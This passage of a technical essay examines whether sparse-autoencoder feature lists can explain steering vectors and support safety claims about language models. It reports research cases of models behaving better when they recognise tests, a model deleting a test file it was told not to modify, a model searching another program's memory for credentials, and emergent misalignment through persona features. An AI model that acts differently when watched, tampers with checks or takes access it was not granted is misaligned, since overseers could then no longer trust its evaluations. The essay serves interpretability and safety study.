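The effect is large in one case, moderate in another, and small or absent in the two later layers. Results with the second seed are nearly the same, so the effect in the earlier layers doesn't depend on one particular dictionary.

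Unlike the other methods' results, this experiment supports a claim about the original vector. The edit removes only v's component along one direction and keeps everything else, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. If removing that component increases harmful compliance, the component was suppressing it. Conmy and Nanda used the same logic when they removed space features from the wedding vector, but here the label also predicted which way the behaviour would change.

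Some of the extra compliance could come from rescaling the vector after removing a component, which makes all its other components longer. If v and u have a cosine of 0.5, the others grow by about 15%. The projection can also remove more than the rejection feature's own contribution. Suppose v is the sum of two features of length 1, rejection and explosives, which have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Then v·u is 1.5, and the projection leaves explosives minus half a unit of rejection. The new vector would push against refusing, whereas deleting the feature would leave it neutral. Steering with v − cᵢdᵢ, which subtracts the feature at its own coefficient, would separate the two effects.

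The most useful control in the paper replaces the SAE with singular value decomposition, which finds the main axes of variation in a set of vectors. Hiramatsu and colleagues took the top 16 axes, treated both directions along each as candidates, and labelled them in the same way. Removing the resulting rejection direction gave 0.107 at Qwen's layer 13 and 0.031 at layer 20. On Llama, removal gave 0.015 at one layer, and the method found no rejection direction at the other. The SAE's directions were better targets for removal, by a wide margin at layer 13. A further control would remove a feature with a different label, such as explosives, and check that compliance rises less. That would also show how much the rescaling matters.

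Another control replaced the SAE's features with 16 randomly chosen difference vectors and put them through the same labelling and filtering. Across two datasets and four combinations of model and layer, 13 of the random vectors passed the filter, compared with 36 SAE features. The random vectors that passed usually steered more consistently than the plain difference in means, even though they didn't come from a decomposition. Some of the apparent purity of filtered features therefore comes from the filter, which selects vectors with consistent effects. The SAE still produced more usable candidates, and in most cases more consistent ones.

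The claim about rejection is better supported than the idea that the list fully describes the unsafe vector. When the SAE for Qwen's layer 13 had 64 features instead of 16, it split hacking into malware, software flaws and attacks that overload a server, and 18 features passed the filter instead of 7. Hiramatsu and colleagues say the decomposition isn't unique. They also found that when the model was given general instructions, adding this layer's unsafe vector mostly made it bring up cyberattacks, so "unsafe" was too broad a name for the vector even apart from the claim about rejection.

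With the difference-in-means vectors scaled up to the typical length of the SAE's training data, 9 to 14 of the 16 features were active, and the reconstructions closely matched the originals in direction, with an average cosine of 0.96. The remaining error is still at least 28% of the vector's length, and in an unfavourable case it could contain the whole steering effect. Steering with both the 16-feature reconstruction and the original vector on the same prompts would show how much of the behaviour the features account for.

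## Different vectors that produce the same behaviour

Vectors with very little in common can have the same effect on a model. So even if a model behaves identically when steered with a reconstructed vector and with the original, the reconstruction may not contain the right features.

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For a small push, the outputs change in proportion to the steering vector:

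o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here o is the list of scores for every possible next token, and J, the Jacobian, is a matrix of how fast each score changes with each entry of the activation. Now suppose that a direction n has no effect on any score, so that Jn = 0. Such directions make up the null space of J. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n steers like v, as far as this approximation goes. So do v + 2n, v − 5n and so on. A single such direction gives infinitely many vectors that nobody could tell apart from the outputs.

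If a behaviour depends only on the second coordinate, the direction (1, 0) is in the null space. Subtracting 8 times that direction from the earlier vector (3, 1) gives (−5, 1), so both vectors have the same effect on the behaviour. If the first coordinate is a feature labelled "formal writing", one explanation lists 3 units of formal writing and the other lists −5. Both lists describe their vectors correctly, but formal writing does not affect the behaviour in either case.

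A large reconstruction error can therefore be harmless, because the missing part may lie in the null space. For example, replacing (3, 1) with (0, 1) omits only (3, 0), which lies in the null space.

A reconstruction can therefore reproduce the behaviour and still label the vector incorrectly. If a solver returned (−5, 1) as its reconstruction of (3, 1), the behaviour would match perfectly, but the largest coefficient would have the wrong sign. A search for the nearest vector would avoid this error, but task vector cleaning optimises the behaviour, and only its penalty on coefficients discourages such changes. Measuring the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is −0.87, would reveal the error.

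An explanation can pass both checks and still mislead readers about which feature causes the behaviour. The list "3 of formal writing, 1 of the second feature" reproduces the original vector exactly, but a reader will probably credit the behaviour to formal writing because its coefficient is larger. Any number of the 48 features that cover half of the autonomy vector in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B could likewise be irrelevant to autonomy.

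When the only evidence is a single behaviour score, different vectors can produce the same result even if J has no null space. To first order, the score depends on v only through g·v, where g is the gradient, so adding a vector perpendicular to g doesn't change the score. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 are perpendicular to g. Vectors with the same effect can also be perpendicular to each other. The squared cosines between g and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than 1, so if a cosine of 0.1 is enough to produce the behaviour, as many as 100 such vectors could each produce it.

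### How strong the experiments are

The proof requires a null space, and a language model might not have an exact one. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has entries, so J could have full rank, and then every direction would affect some score. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that most directions have a negligible effect in practice. They collected activations on 200 prompts and found that these varied noticeably along about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and between 116 and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B.

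But this measures which directions activations vary along, not which directions affect the later layers. Activations on 200 English prompts might hardly vary along a direction for French, yet adding that direction could still change the output completely. The sample also limits the count, because 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they haven't verified that the two kinds of null space coincide.

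Their main experiment covers five traits, including formality and politeness. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random direction of length 1 at right angles to it, and had classifiers score the model's output. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything under 0.2 as negligible. With ten random directions per trait, d averaged about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

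The result is less impressive than it sounds. The paper doesn't give the steering vector's length. If it were 10, adding a direction of length 1 would turn the vector by less than six degrees. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions also has a typical cosine of only 0.016 with g, so we would expect adding one to barely change a single trait score, even in a model with no null space.

An appendix uses random directions as long as v and compares next-token scores. In Qwen, steering with v moved the scores by a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and adding the random direction moved them about as far again, by 41 to 118. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that an unrelated random vector of the same length lands even further from v's outputs. The distance for v plus the random direction is 0.67 to 0.73 times the distance for the unrelated vector in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times in Llama.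 But geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because v plus a perpendicular vector of equal length is |v| away from v, while an unrelated vector is about √2|v| away. Only the Llama ratios, which are all below 0.71, suggest that the model is at all insensitive to the added direction.

They also compared each difference in means with the main axis of variation among the same activations. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the classifier scores under steering differed by a d of at most about 0.25. Very different vectors may steer alike, or neither may steer much, since the comparison measures only the difference between their effects. Steering with the second vector reversed would help to distinguish these explanations. To first order, its effect should reverse too, and if it doesn't, the vector probably had little effect to begin with.

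In a test across different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to high variance in the classifiers, but d divides by the standard deviation, so more variance would normally make d smaller.

The theorem is sound, then, but the experiments don't establish how many vectors are equivalent in a real model. That depends on how closely one looks:

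- **Stronger steering.** A direction that does nothing by itself may still strengthen or cancel another one once the push is large enough for curvature to matter. The linear picture also suits some behaviours better than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is more reliable when the differences between individual training examples point in similar directions, and takes this agreement as a sign that a straight line describes the behaviour well.
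- **More prompts.** J is different for every prompt, so n has to be in the null space for all of them, and each new prompt can only shrink the set. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect it to stop shrinking because the prompts all test the same few output directions, but they illustrate this instead of measuring it.
- **More layers.** Two vectors could produce the same output and different activations on the way there. Their analysis considers only the steered layer and the output, so it leaves out this evidence.

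### Effects the model doesn't normally produce

A vector can also work by a route that the model doesn't use when it runs unsteered. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a tiny network that has three hidden values. The first varies with the input, but nothing later depends on it. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output. The third varies with the input and determines the output.

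The experiment replaces the component of one input's hidden state along a chosen direction with the same component from another input. Using the sum of the first two values as the direction has the same effect as using the third value. The first value identifies the input, and the edit carries that information into the second value, which affects the output. Anyone judging by the effect alone would conclude that the network stores the property in its first two values.

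*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a real language model in which patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire output gave −8% on the same measure. When editing one part has a much larger effect than replacing the whole, the network probably doesn't produce that effect by itself. A direction that passes this check could still be mislabelled, because the check concerns only the size of the effect.

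Steering adds a vector instead of swapping values, so it can push along the dormant direction without a contribution from the first value. A feature might therefore steer a model well even if it plays no part in the same behaviour on ordinary text.

### Refusal vectors that share a circuit

Researchers can test whether different vectors act through the same pathways in a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They computed one vector as a difference in means, trained a second to make replies with the desired behaviour more likely, and trained a third to favour those replies over matched replies without it. All three steered refusal about equally well, but the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

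To trace the route, Cheng and colleagues ran the model with and without steering and estimated how much of the change in the next token passed through each connection from one component, such as an attention head, to a later one. They averaged gradients over ten steering strengths to make these estimates. They kept only the highest-scoring connections, held everything else at its unsteered value, and measured how much of the steering effect remained. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect on the model's next-token preferences.

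The three vectors' circuits overlapped by about 90%, measured as the share of the smaller circuit that is also in the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10%.

This is good evidence that vectors with low cosines can act through the same components. It is weaker evidence that they do the same thing there, because one attention head can carry many different signals and the overlap measures only which components are connected. The vectors also weren't fully independent, because the training data for the two learned vectors included replies the model wrote while steered by the difference-in-means vector. All the vectors acted at the same layer, and the study tested only refusal.

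### Reading a vector through the attention heads

With the circuits, Cheng and colleagues could interpret a steering vector that looks meaningless by itself. An attention head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier token, and values, which supply the content passed along. Hardly any of the most important connections in the refusal circuits affected the attention pattern.

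The effect on the values is easy to separate out. Before an activation reaches the head, the model divides it by a measure of its size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Call these weights γ. The head then multiplies the result by a matrix W, which combines its value and output matrices. Apart from the division, all of this is linear, so an activation h + αs splits into a part from h and a part from the steering vector s. The second part is always a multiple of

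(s ⊙ γ)W

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The prompt affects only the multiple. Because the same s is present at every token, it doesn't matter which tokens the head attends to: a weighted average of identical vectors points the same way. Each head therefore turns the steering vector into one fixed vector of its own, which Cheng and colleagues call a steering value vector.

They read these vectors with the logit lens, which takes a vector's dot product with each vocabulary token's output vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens. One of the trained vectors in Gemma gave web-page fragments such as "httphttps" and "disambiguazione" when read directly, but "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety" when first passed through head 1 of layer 16. The difference-in-means vector for Llama was also unreadable directly but readable through the heads.

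The tokens in these examples were hand-picked from the top 20, so they look tidier than the full lists. The same head also doesn't always produce similar tokens for different vectors. Head 6 of layer 25 gave words about harm for two of Gemma's vectors, but none appeared in the top 100 for the third. One important head seemed to work against the steering, since its tokens made sense only after Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign. The three vectors therefore affect refusal in much the same way, even though they don't send the same content through every head.

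To find out which routes matter, they blocked each in turn while steering with the difference in means. The figures are averages over three models, now including Qwen 3 8B, and over prompts where steering increased refusal and prompts where it reduced it:

| What Cheng and colleagues blocked | Loss of steering effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention patterns | 8.8 |
| The steering vector's direct input to the MLP layers | 45.2 |
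| The steering vector's direct input to the attention values | 47.0 |
| All changes to the attention values | 64.0 |

The steering value vectors therefore account for much of the effect, but a list of their tokens would leave out whatever the vector does through the MLP layers, which the study doesn't try to interpret.

Cheng and colleagues also set most of the steering vector's entries to zero, keeping those they identified as useful from gradients. Removing about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama preserved most of the effect on refusal. The remaining entries in the three vectors overlapped much more than expected by chance. So the vectors seem to share a small useful part and differ mainly in the rest, as we would expect if most of each vector were close to the null space for refusal.

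This figure is a share of the vector's entries, not of its length, and the entries that remain may be among the largest. Dropping the smallest entries, without using gradients, also worked until about 80% were removed. When entries were removed at random, most of the effect remained up to about 40% removal, so the useful part is also somewhat redundant.

### Same refusal rate, different refusals

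Whether two vectors count as producing the same behaviour depends on what the researcher measures. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made eleven refusal directions from different kinds of request, including unsafe, incomplete and impossible ones. Most had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Adding any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with nearly the same trade-off between the two.

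Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect. At the strength reported for Gemma 2 9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of prompts, which leaves little room for the rates to differ. The refusals themselves did differ. A direction made from questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it wasn't human, and a direction made from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

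The directions differed even more clearly when they were removed. In Qwen-7B-Chat, removing a direction eliminated from about 1% to 74% of refusals, depending on the direction. Measuring only how often the model refused when each vector was added would have made them look interchangeable.

Joad and colleagues found that the SAE features behind these directions include a small core shared by many kinds of refusal and a longer tail specific to particular styles or subjects. An explanation containing only the core features could pass a test of refusal rates and still fail to predict what the model says when it refuses.

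### Explaining a vector by its effects

If outputs can't determine what a vector contains, one option is to describe what it does instead. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use an SAE for this, but apply it to the text that the steered model writes:

1. Generate many short texts with steering and many without.
2. Run both sets of text back through the model and record how active each SAE feature is.
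3. Subtract the unsteered averages from the steered ones.

This method lists the features that become more or less common in the model's writing. Two vectors that make the model write the same things get the same list, whatever they contain, so (3, 1) and (−5, 1) would get the same explanation.

Some of the lists are surprising. In Gemma 2 2B, feature 12904 fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding it makes the model write years, and the features that increase include ones for the number two and for the last digit of a year. This is because the feature promotes what should come after the month, but a reader with only the label would have predicted months. Similarly, a feature that fires on "say" increases one for "hello".

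The lists are also noisy. The largest increase for the month feature, over three times the next largest, belongs to a feature that fires on 45% of all tokens and has no clear meaning. The lists omit any effect that the dictionary has no feature for.

Chalnev and colleagues then used these measurements to build better vectors, a method they call SAE-TS. They measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors, taken from a larger SAE, each at a strength that damaged the model's predictions by the same amount. They fitted a linear rule, y = xM + b, which predicts the feature changes y from a steering vector x. To target feature j, they take column j of M and subtract a correction for the changes that happen whatever vector one adds:

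s = Mⱼ/|Mⱼ| − Mb/|Mb|

The experiments covered nine topics, including weddings, anger and London. GPT-4o-mini rated each text for topic and coherence, and the overall score was the product of the two ratings. At the best strength for each method, SAE-TS averaged 0.360, the difference in means 0.217, and the direction of the relevant SAE feature 0.129. The gap was wider for London, where the scores were 0.538, 0.048 and 0.006, respectively. SAE-TS had a smaller advantage in Gemma 2 9B, where the difference in means scored highest on four of the nine topics.

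The linear rule is useful, but it isn't an exact account of steering. Chalnev and colleagues solved it for a vector that should raise the target feature and change nothing else, but this approach averaged only 0.120. The tests also used models without chat training and completions of 32 tokens, so they provide little evidence about refusal or other behaviours that develop over a conversation.

Someone checking a reconstruction could use the measurement without the rest of the method. They could steer with v and with Dc, then compare the two lists of feature changes. This would compare thousands of effects at once instead of a single score, but it could still miss differences that don't affect the text.

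### Texts that match a direction

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, explain a vector with examples instead of labels. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write text that matches it. The reward comes from running the text through the original model and finding the token whose activation is closest to the direction:

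score(v, text) = largest cosine between v and h at any token in the text

Training needs no labels, and anyone can check a text's score by running the model once. The texts mostly read naturally. For a vector built from calls to action, the generator wrote "Discover the wave impact now! Engage with our guidance!"

This method uses the direction itself, so its strengths are the opposite of SAE-TS's. It would probably produce very different texts for the vectors (3, 1) and (−5, 1), although they steer identically. For the month feature, it would presumably produce dates containing months, without showing that years follow when someone steers with the feature.

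De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the texts on two sets of steering vectors. One set contains differences in means for 334 concepts, and the other contains trained vectors for 119 personality traits and attitudes. A language model read eight texts for each vector and chose among ten descriptions. These are the percentages it got right:

| What the judge read | Concepts | Traits |
|---|---|---|
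| Texts written to match the vector | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| Descriptions from a model trained to put activations into words | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Best matches from 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Text from the model steered with the vector | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| Labelled examples of the concept or trait | 99.4 | 99.2 |

The method did much worse on code (69.5%) and mathematics (42.1%), where even labelled examples were harder to identify. It also works less well when a concept is about form. For a vector representing structured lists, all 64 texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge based its answer on the content.

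On the 334 concepts, the judge did better with the matching texts than with the steered model's writing. So a direction can clearly match a concept even when steering with it doesn't produce recognisable examples. De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that a high cosine doesn't rule out a mistaken account of what a direction means.

Choosing the right name from ten is also much easier than predicting what a vector will do, because the judge doesn't have to say how strong the effect will be, which prompts it will work on, or what else will change. For the "unsafe" vector that Hiramatsu and colleagues took apart, a judge who saw "unsafe answers" beside nine unrelated concepts would probably choose it and score a point, without learning that the vector usually fails to make the model comply.

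## When a feature explanation can support a safety claim

A developer who uses a steering vector in a safety argument may be claiming any of three things about it:

- adding or removing the vector changes a behaviour;
- the change comes from particular named features;
- the vector does nothing else of concern.

It is easy to slide from one claim to another, but good evidence for one can be almost no evidence for the next.

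### What each claim needs

Researchers can show that a vector changes a behaviour by running the model with and without it and including some controls, without decomposing the vector into features. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that came with that model, gives an example. Researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. It misbehaved in none of them, and more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests. With the most effective ones, it misbehaved in 8 or 9% of scenarios, a result that doesn't depend on whether the directions were named correctly.

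Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on awareness of being tested. This conclusion does depend on the names. The main alternative raised in the card is that a vector might combine awareness of tests with something like ethical behaviour, so that suppressing one suppresses both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the prompts used to make the vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activate the features don't seem to be about ethics.

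Those arguments are reasonable, but they rely on labels, and one of the card's results leaves the question open. All 14 directions reduced the model's remarks about tests, yet some left misbehaviour at zero. This could be because the directions that raised misbehaviour contained something extra, or because the model had several representations of being tested, with different roles, which is Anthropic's preferred reading.

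The claim that a vector does nothing else of concern is the hardest to support. Suppose a published list covers the labelled features Dc′. The original vector is then

v = Dc′ + u, where u = D(c − c′) + r

The vector u contains everything missing from the list, namely the unlabelled features D(c − c′) and the reconstruction error r. Even if Dc′ reproduces the whole effect on refusal, u might make the model less honest or worse at spotting bugs. The labelled features could have such side effects too.

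Testing can only put an upper bound on how often a side effect occurs. If the side effect never appears in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 3% for 100 prompts. Showing that it occurs less than once in 10,000 prompts would take about 30,000 trials in which it never appears, and the result would apply only to prompts like those tested.

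A feature list can't fill this gap by omission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case where the model deleted a test file that it had instructions not to modify. Anthropic read the model's activations with a second model that puts them into words. On about 10% of tokens, the descriptions mentioned a grader, although the model never wrote about one. The SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one. (The model that produces the descriptions can also make things up, so the SAE's silence might be right, but Anthropic considered that less likely given how many tokens were involved.)

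### A test protocol

The following tests would separate the three claims for a given vector:

1. Steer with v, with the full reconstruction Dc, with the labelled features Dc′, with the error r and with everything unlisted, u. Use the same strengths throughout, and keep each part at the length it has inside v.
2. Steer with controls as long as the vectors they are controls for. One control is a random direction. Another keeps the list's coefficients but assigns them to randomly chosen features that fire about as often.
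3. Compare the results prompt by prompt, and measure behaviours that the vector isn't supposed to change.
4. Decompose v again with a second dictionary, preferably one with a different random seed and different training text, since either can change the features.
5. Use the labels to predict an effect that nobody has measured yet, write the prediction down, and test it.

The table shows invented results for a vector that raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points. Each number is the rise that one edit produces by itself.

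| v | Dc | Dc′ | r | u | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 36 | 1 | 3 | The labelled features account for nearly all of the measured effect. |
| 40 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 29 | The dictionary captures the effect, but the list is too short. |
| 40 | 12 | 10 | 27 | 29 | Most of the effect comes from the error, and the labels explain about a quarter. |
| 40 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | No part works alone, so the parts interact or the model needs a minimum push. |
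| 40 | 36 | 35 | 33 | 34 | Either part is enough alone, so the strength is too high to compare them. |

In the last two rows, the effects of the parts don't add up to the effect of the whole, so it makes no sense to say what share of the effect the labels explain. Testing other steering strengths may help. The top row is the best outcome for the labels, but it applies only to refusals. Even that outcome wouldn't rule out that different features could have produced the same rise, because vectors with little in common can steer a model in similar ways.

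A second dictionary gives a partial check on the feature labels. If both reconstructions steer like the original vector v and one feature list is roughly a finer version of the other, we can have more confidence in the labels. If both steer like v but the labels are unrelated, we should trust the measured effect and treat both lists as guesses. If only one reconstruction works, the other dictionary probably lacks something needed to reproduce v's effect.

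### What controls have changed

Controls matter because strong enough steering in any direction can change a model's behaviour. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, steering away from ten randomly chosen SAE features caused no misbehaviour. If each feature was tested on all 100 scenarios, that is none in 1,000 runs, so a misbehaviour rate of 8 or 9 in 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance or general disruption. Steering away from the random features did make the model mention tests somewhat less often.

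The random features were a better control for some vectors than for others. Anthropic gave them the same length as the ten features under test. The other four directions were differences between pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Anthropic multiplied these by a common factor without matching their lengths to those of the random features, so some of them may have steered the model more strongly than the random features did.

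The same kind of control gave a less clear result for the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model describes automated audits, in which another AI system tries to draw out bad behaviour over a long conversation. Steering against awareness of tests modestly increased misbehaviour, but steering against random features had a similar, weaker effect. Anthropic inferred that some of the increase, though probably not all, came from the disturbance caused by steering itself. Without the random features, readers could easily have attributed the whole increase to reduced awareness of being tested.

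Random features are usually a harder test than random directions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a control that resembled its steering vectors even more closely. It took the difference in activations between paired sentences unrelated to alignment, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". A vector for evaluation awareness that beats this control has a larger effect than an arbitrary contrast between two sentences would produce.

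Controls also help test labels. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave models a blank white image, added one SAE feature inside the image encoder, prompted the model to describe the image, and used the description as the feature's label. Random vectors of equal length and randomly chosen features gave substantially worse labels on every measure, so the descriptions depended on the feature and not only on the blank image being disturbed.

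### Prompts and side effects

Two vectors can have the same average effect but work on different prompts. Suppose v and its reconstruction Dc each make the model refuse 50 of 100 requests. If their effects are unrelated, only about 25 requests will be refused with both vectors. Running v twice with different random sampling gives a baseline. If the two runs of v agree on 90 requests, but v and Dc agree on only 60, the reconstruction doesn't have the same effect as v.

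This is a realistic worry because steering is already uneven. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Effects vary a lot between prompts, and steering is unreliable for many of the behaviours even where it works on average. The thesis also finds that vectors trained for the same behaviour with seven different styles of prompt point in distinct directions but perform about equally well, and that datasets that are hard to steer with one style tend to be hard with the others. A reconstruction could therefore match v's average effect, and even its pattern of successes across datasets, without containing what v contains.

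To limit side effects, researchers usually look for the strongest steering that leaves the model coherent. In 2024 Anthropic reported a "sweet spot" for feature steering, from −5 to 5 on its scale, where steering did little harm to the model's capabilities. The range was the same for every feature in the study. This limit is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model's choices change in the intended way within the range.

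How researchers handle broken output can also change the result. The Sonnet 4.5 analysis sensibly left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. But suppose steering garbles 20 of 100 transcripts and the model misbehaves in 8 of the rest. The misbehavior rate is then 10% of usable transcripts but 8% of all transcripts. If the edit tends to garble the cases where the model was about to refuse, leaving them out overstates the effect, so it's best to report both rates.

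The Opus 4.5 card has the broadest set of checks on other behaviours. Steering against several of the awareness vectors made the model more sycophantic and more likely to follow a developer's instructions to mislead users. But some of the vectors made it better behaved, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores by similar amounts. Steering had no significant effect on questions about practical biology. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested is unlikely to have a severe effect on these evaluations. That conclusion about awareness seems right, but anyone planning to deploy one of these vectors would need to know about the changes in sycophancy, whatever their cause.

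### Choosing features and checking their labels

Steering with every feature separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers often choose candidates using attribution scores, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared such scores with measured effects in GPT-2 Small. They scored 116 features for their contribution to classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Then they increased each feature and measured the change in how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

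Three scoring methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But their scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and slightly below zero with the direction. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that the features they pick matter.

Part of this gap probably arises because the scores describe a separate classifier trained on the SAE's features, whereas the steering tests measure the language model's own choice of word. That measure is also noisy, since the model's preference moved the right way only 70 to 77% of the time when Xie and Al-Moubayed added or removed sentiment in a sentence. The first-order estimates in earlier sections avoid the mismatch between classifier and model because they use the gradient of the model's own output, but they are still best used to decide what to test.

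The scores were also barely better than chance at identifying which features changed when the researchers deleted a sentence's only sentiment word (0.520, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They did much better when the researchers added a clause with clear sentiment (0.792). If the same problem applies to steering vectors, attribution could easily miss the features that a vector turns off.

Labels also have systematic errors. Ferrando and colleagues compared their steering-based labels with ordinary ones, which are based on the five images that activate a feature most. They examined the 300 features where the two kinds of label differed most on one measure of quality. In one model, InternVL3, the ordinary method mislabeled 125 background features, such as branches, as animal features because most of the images contained animals. Hiding the parts of each image where the feature was inactive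 reduced the number of these errors to 19, and the steering-based labels had none.

The researchers chose the 300 features because their labels disagreed, so 125 of 300 is not an error rate for labels in general. Steering-based labels also did worse in a test that generated pictures from each label and checked whether they activated the feature more than a random photo did. They succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for ordinary labels. The more the two labels for a feature agreed, the better the ordinary label scored on this kind of test, so using both methods and trusting the labels on which they agree is an easy improvement.

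In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) say that a feature represents a concept if both of these conditions hold: it reliably becomes active when the concept appears, and changing it changes the concept's role in the output. They reproduced the basic results on labelling and steering with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. But steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and they struggled to tell features on similar themes apart. They think current methods often aren't reliable enough for safety-critical uses, and that researchers should concentrate on predicting and controlling outputs.

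A case from the Mythos Preview card shows how a prediction based on a feature's label can fail. An early version of the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task, so it searched another program's memory for them. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search, most strongly when the model suggested using low-level tools to read the memory. Based on the label, we would expect strengthening the feature to increase this kind of searching and weakening it to reduce it.

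Weakening the feature reduced the search, and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, but because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, misbehaviour rose at moderate strengths and fell at higher ones. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has more influence when the feature is strong. These effects all occurred well below the strengths that make the output incoherent.

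If Anthropic had recorded only how often the model searched for credentials, it would have found that steering in either direction had the same effect. A straight line fitted through the results could have had a slope near zero, as if the feature did nothing. The refusals revealed the difference and led to a better description of the feature than "unsafe and risky code". This explanation came after the results, though, so the next step would be to predict when disapproval takes over for another feature and test that prediction.

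### Persona features and emergent misalignment

OpenAI's best-known use of SAE features for safety is in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment is what happens when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice on car repairs, makes it malicious on unrelated questions. The researchers wanted to know what such training changes inside GPT-4o. They proceeded as follows:

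1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer.
2. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose.
3. They took 1,000 of the features that rose most and steered the original model with each.
4. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

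Strengthening these features made the original model misaligned, and weakening them made the badly trained models behave better. The most effective one, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth by how much it had risen, so a list ordered by coefficient would have put nine less effective features above it.

The ranking in step 2 is an encode-then-subtract decomposition of how training changed the average activation. The main experiments steer with single features from that list, not with the whole change or a reconstruction of it. Steering with one feature's direction involves no reconstruction error, so only the feature's label can be wrong. But the experiments don't show how much of the training's effect the ten features account for. The steering strengths were also chosen for their effect and to stay within the coherence limit, not to match how much training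 had raised each feature.

The evidence that these features matter is still good, because the researchers weakened them in misaligned models as well as strengthening them in a normal one. Evidence from outside the SAE also supports the label. Reasoning models that OpenAI rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona or a well-known jailbreak character. The toxic persona feature's activation also separated misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before the models' sampled answers revealed a problem, and a successful prediction like this is stronger evidence than another plausible label would be.

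*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned models back almost to the normal rate. The paper also reports that bad training weakens some features, including ones related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI ranked features by how much they increased, so its list couldn't include weakened ones. The ten features may therefore be a good account of what drives the misalignment but an incomplete account of what the training did.

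The measure of misalignment is narrow too. Wang and colleagues count malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a non-malicious wish for more power. A claim that weakening the toxic persona feature makes a model safe in general would need much wider tests.

### Steering models that may know they are being tested

System cards use steering mainly to study how a model would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested. The table compares four uses of features or steering vectors in safety work, with the Mythos Preview analysis split in two.

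| Model | What researchers steered with | Named features | Reconstructed vector tested? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | single features | ten, including "toxic persona" | not in the main experiments | persona features control emergent misalignment |
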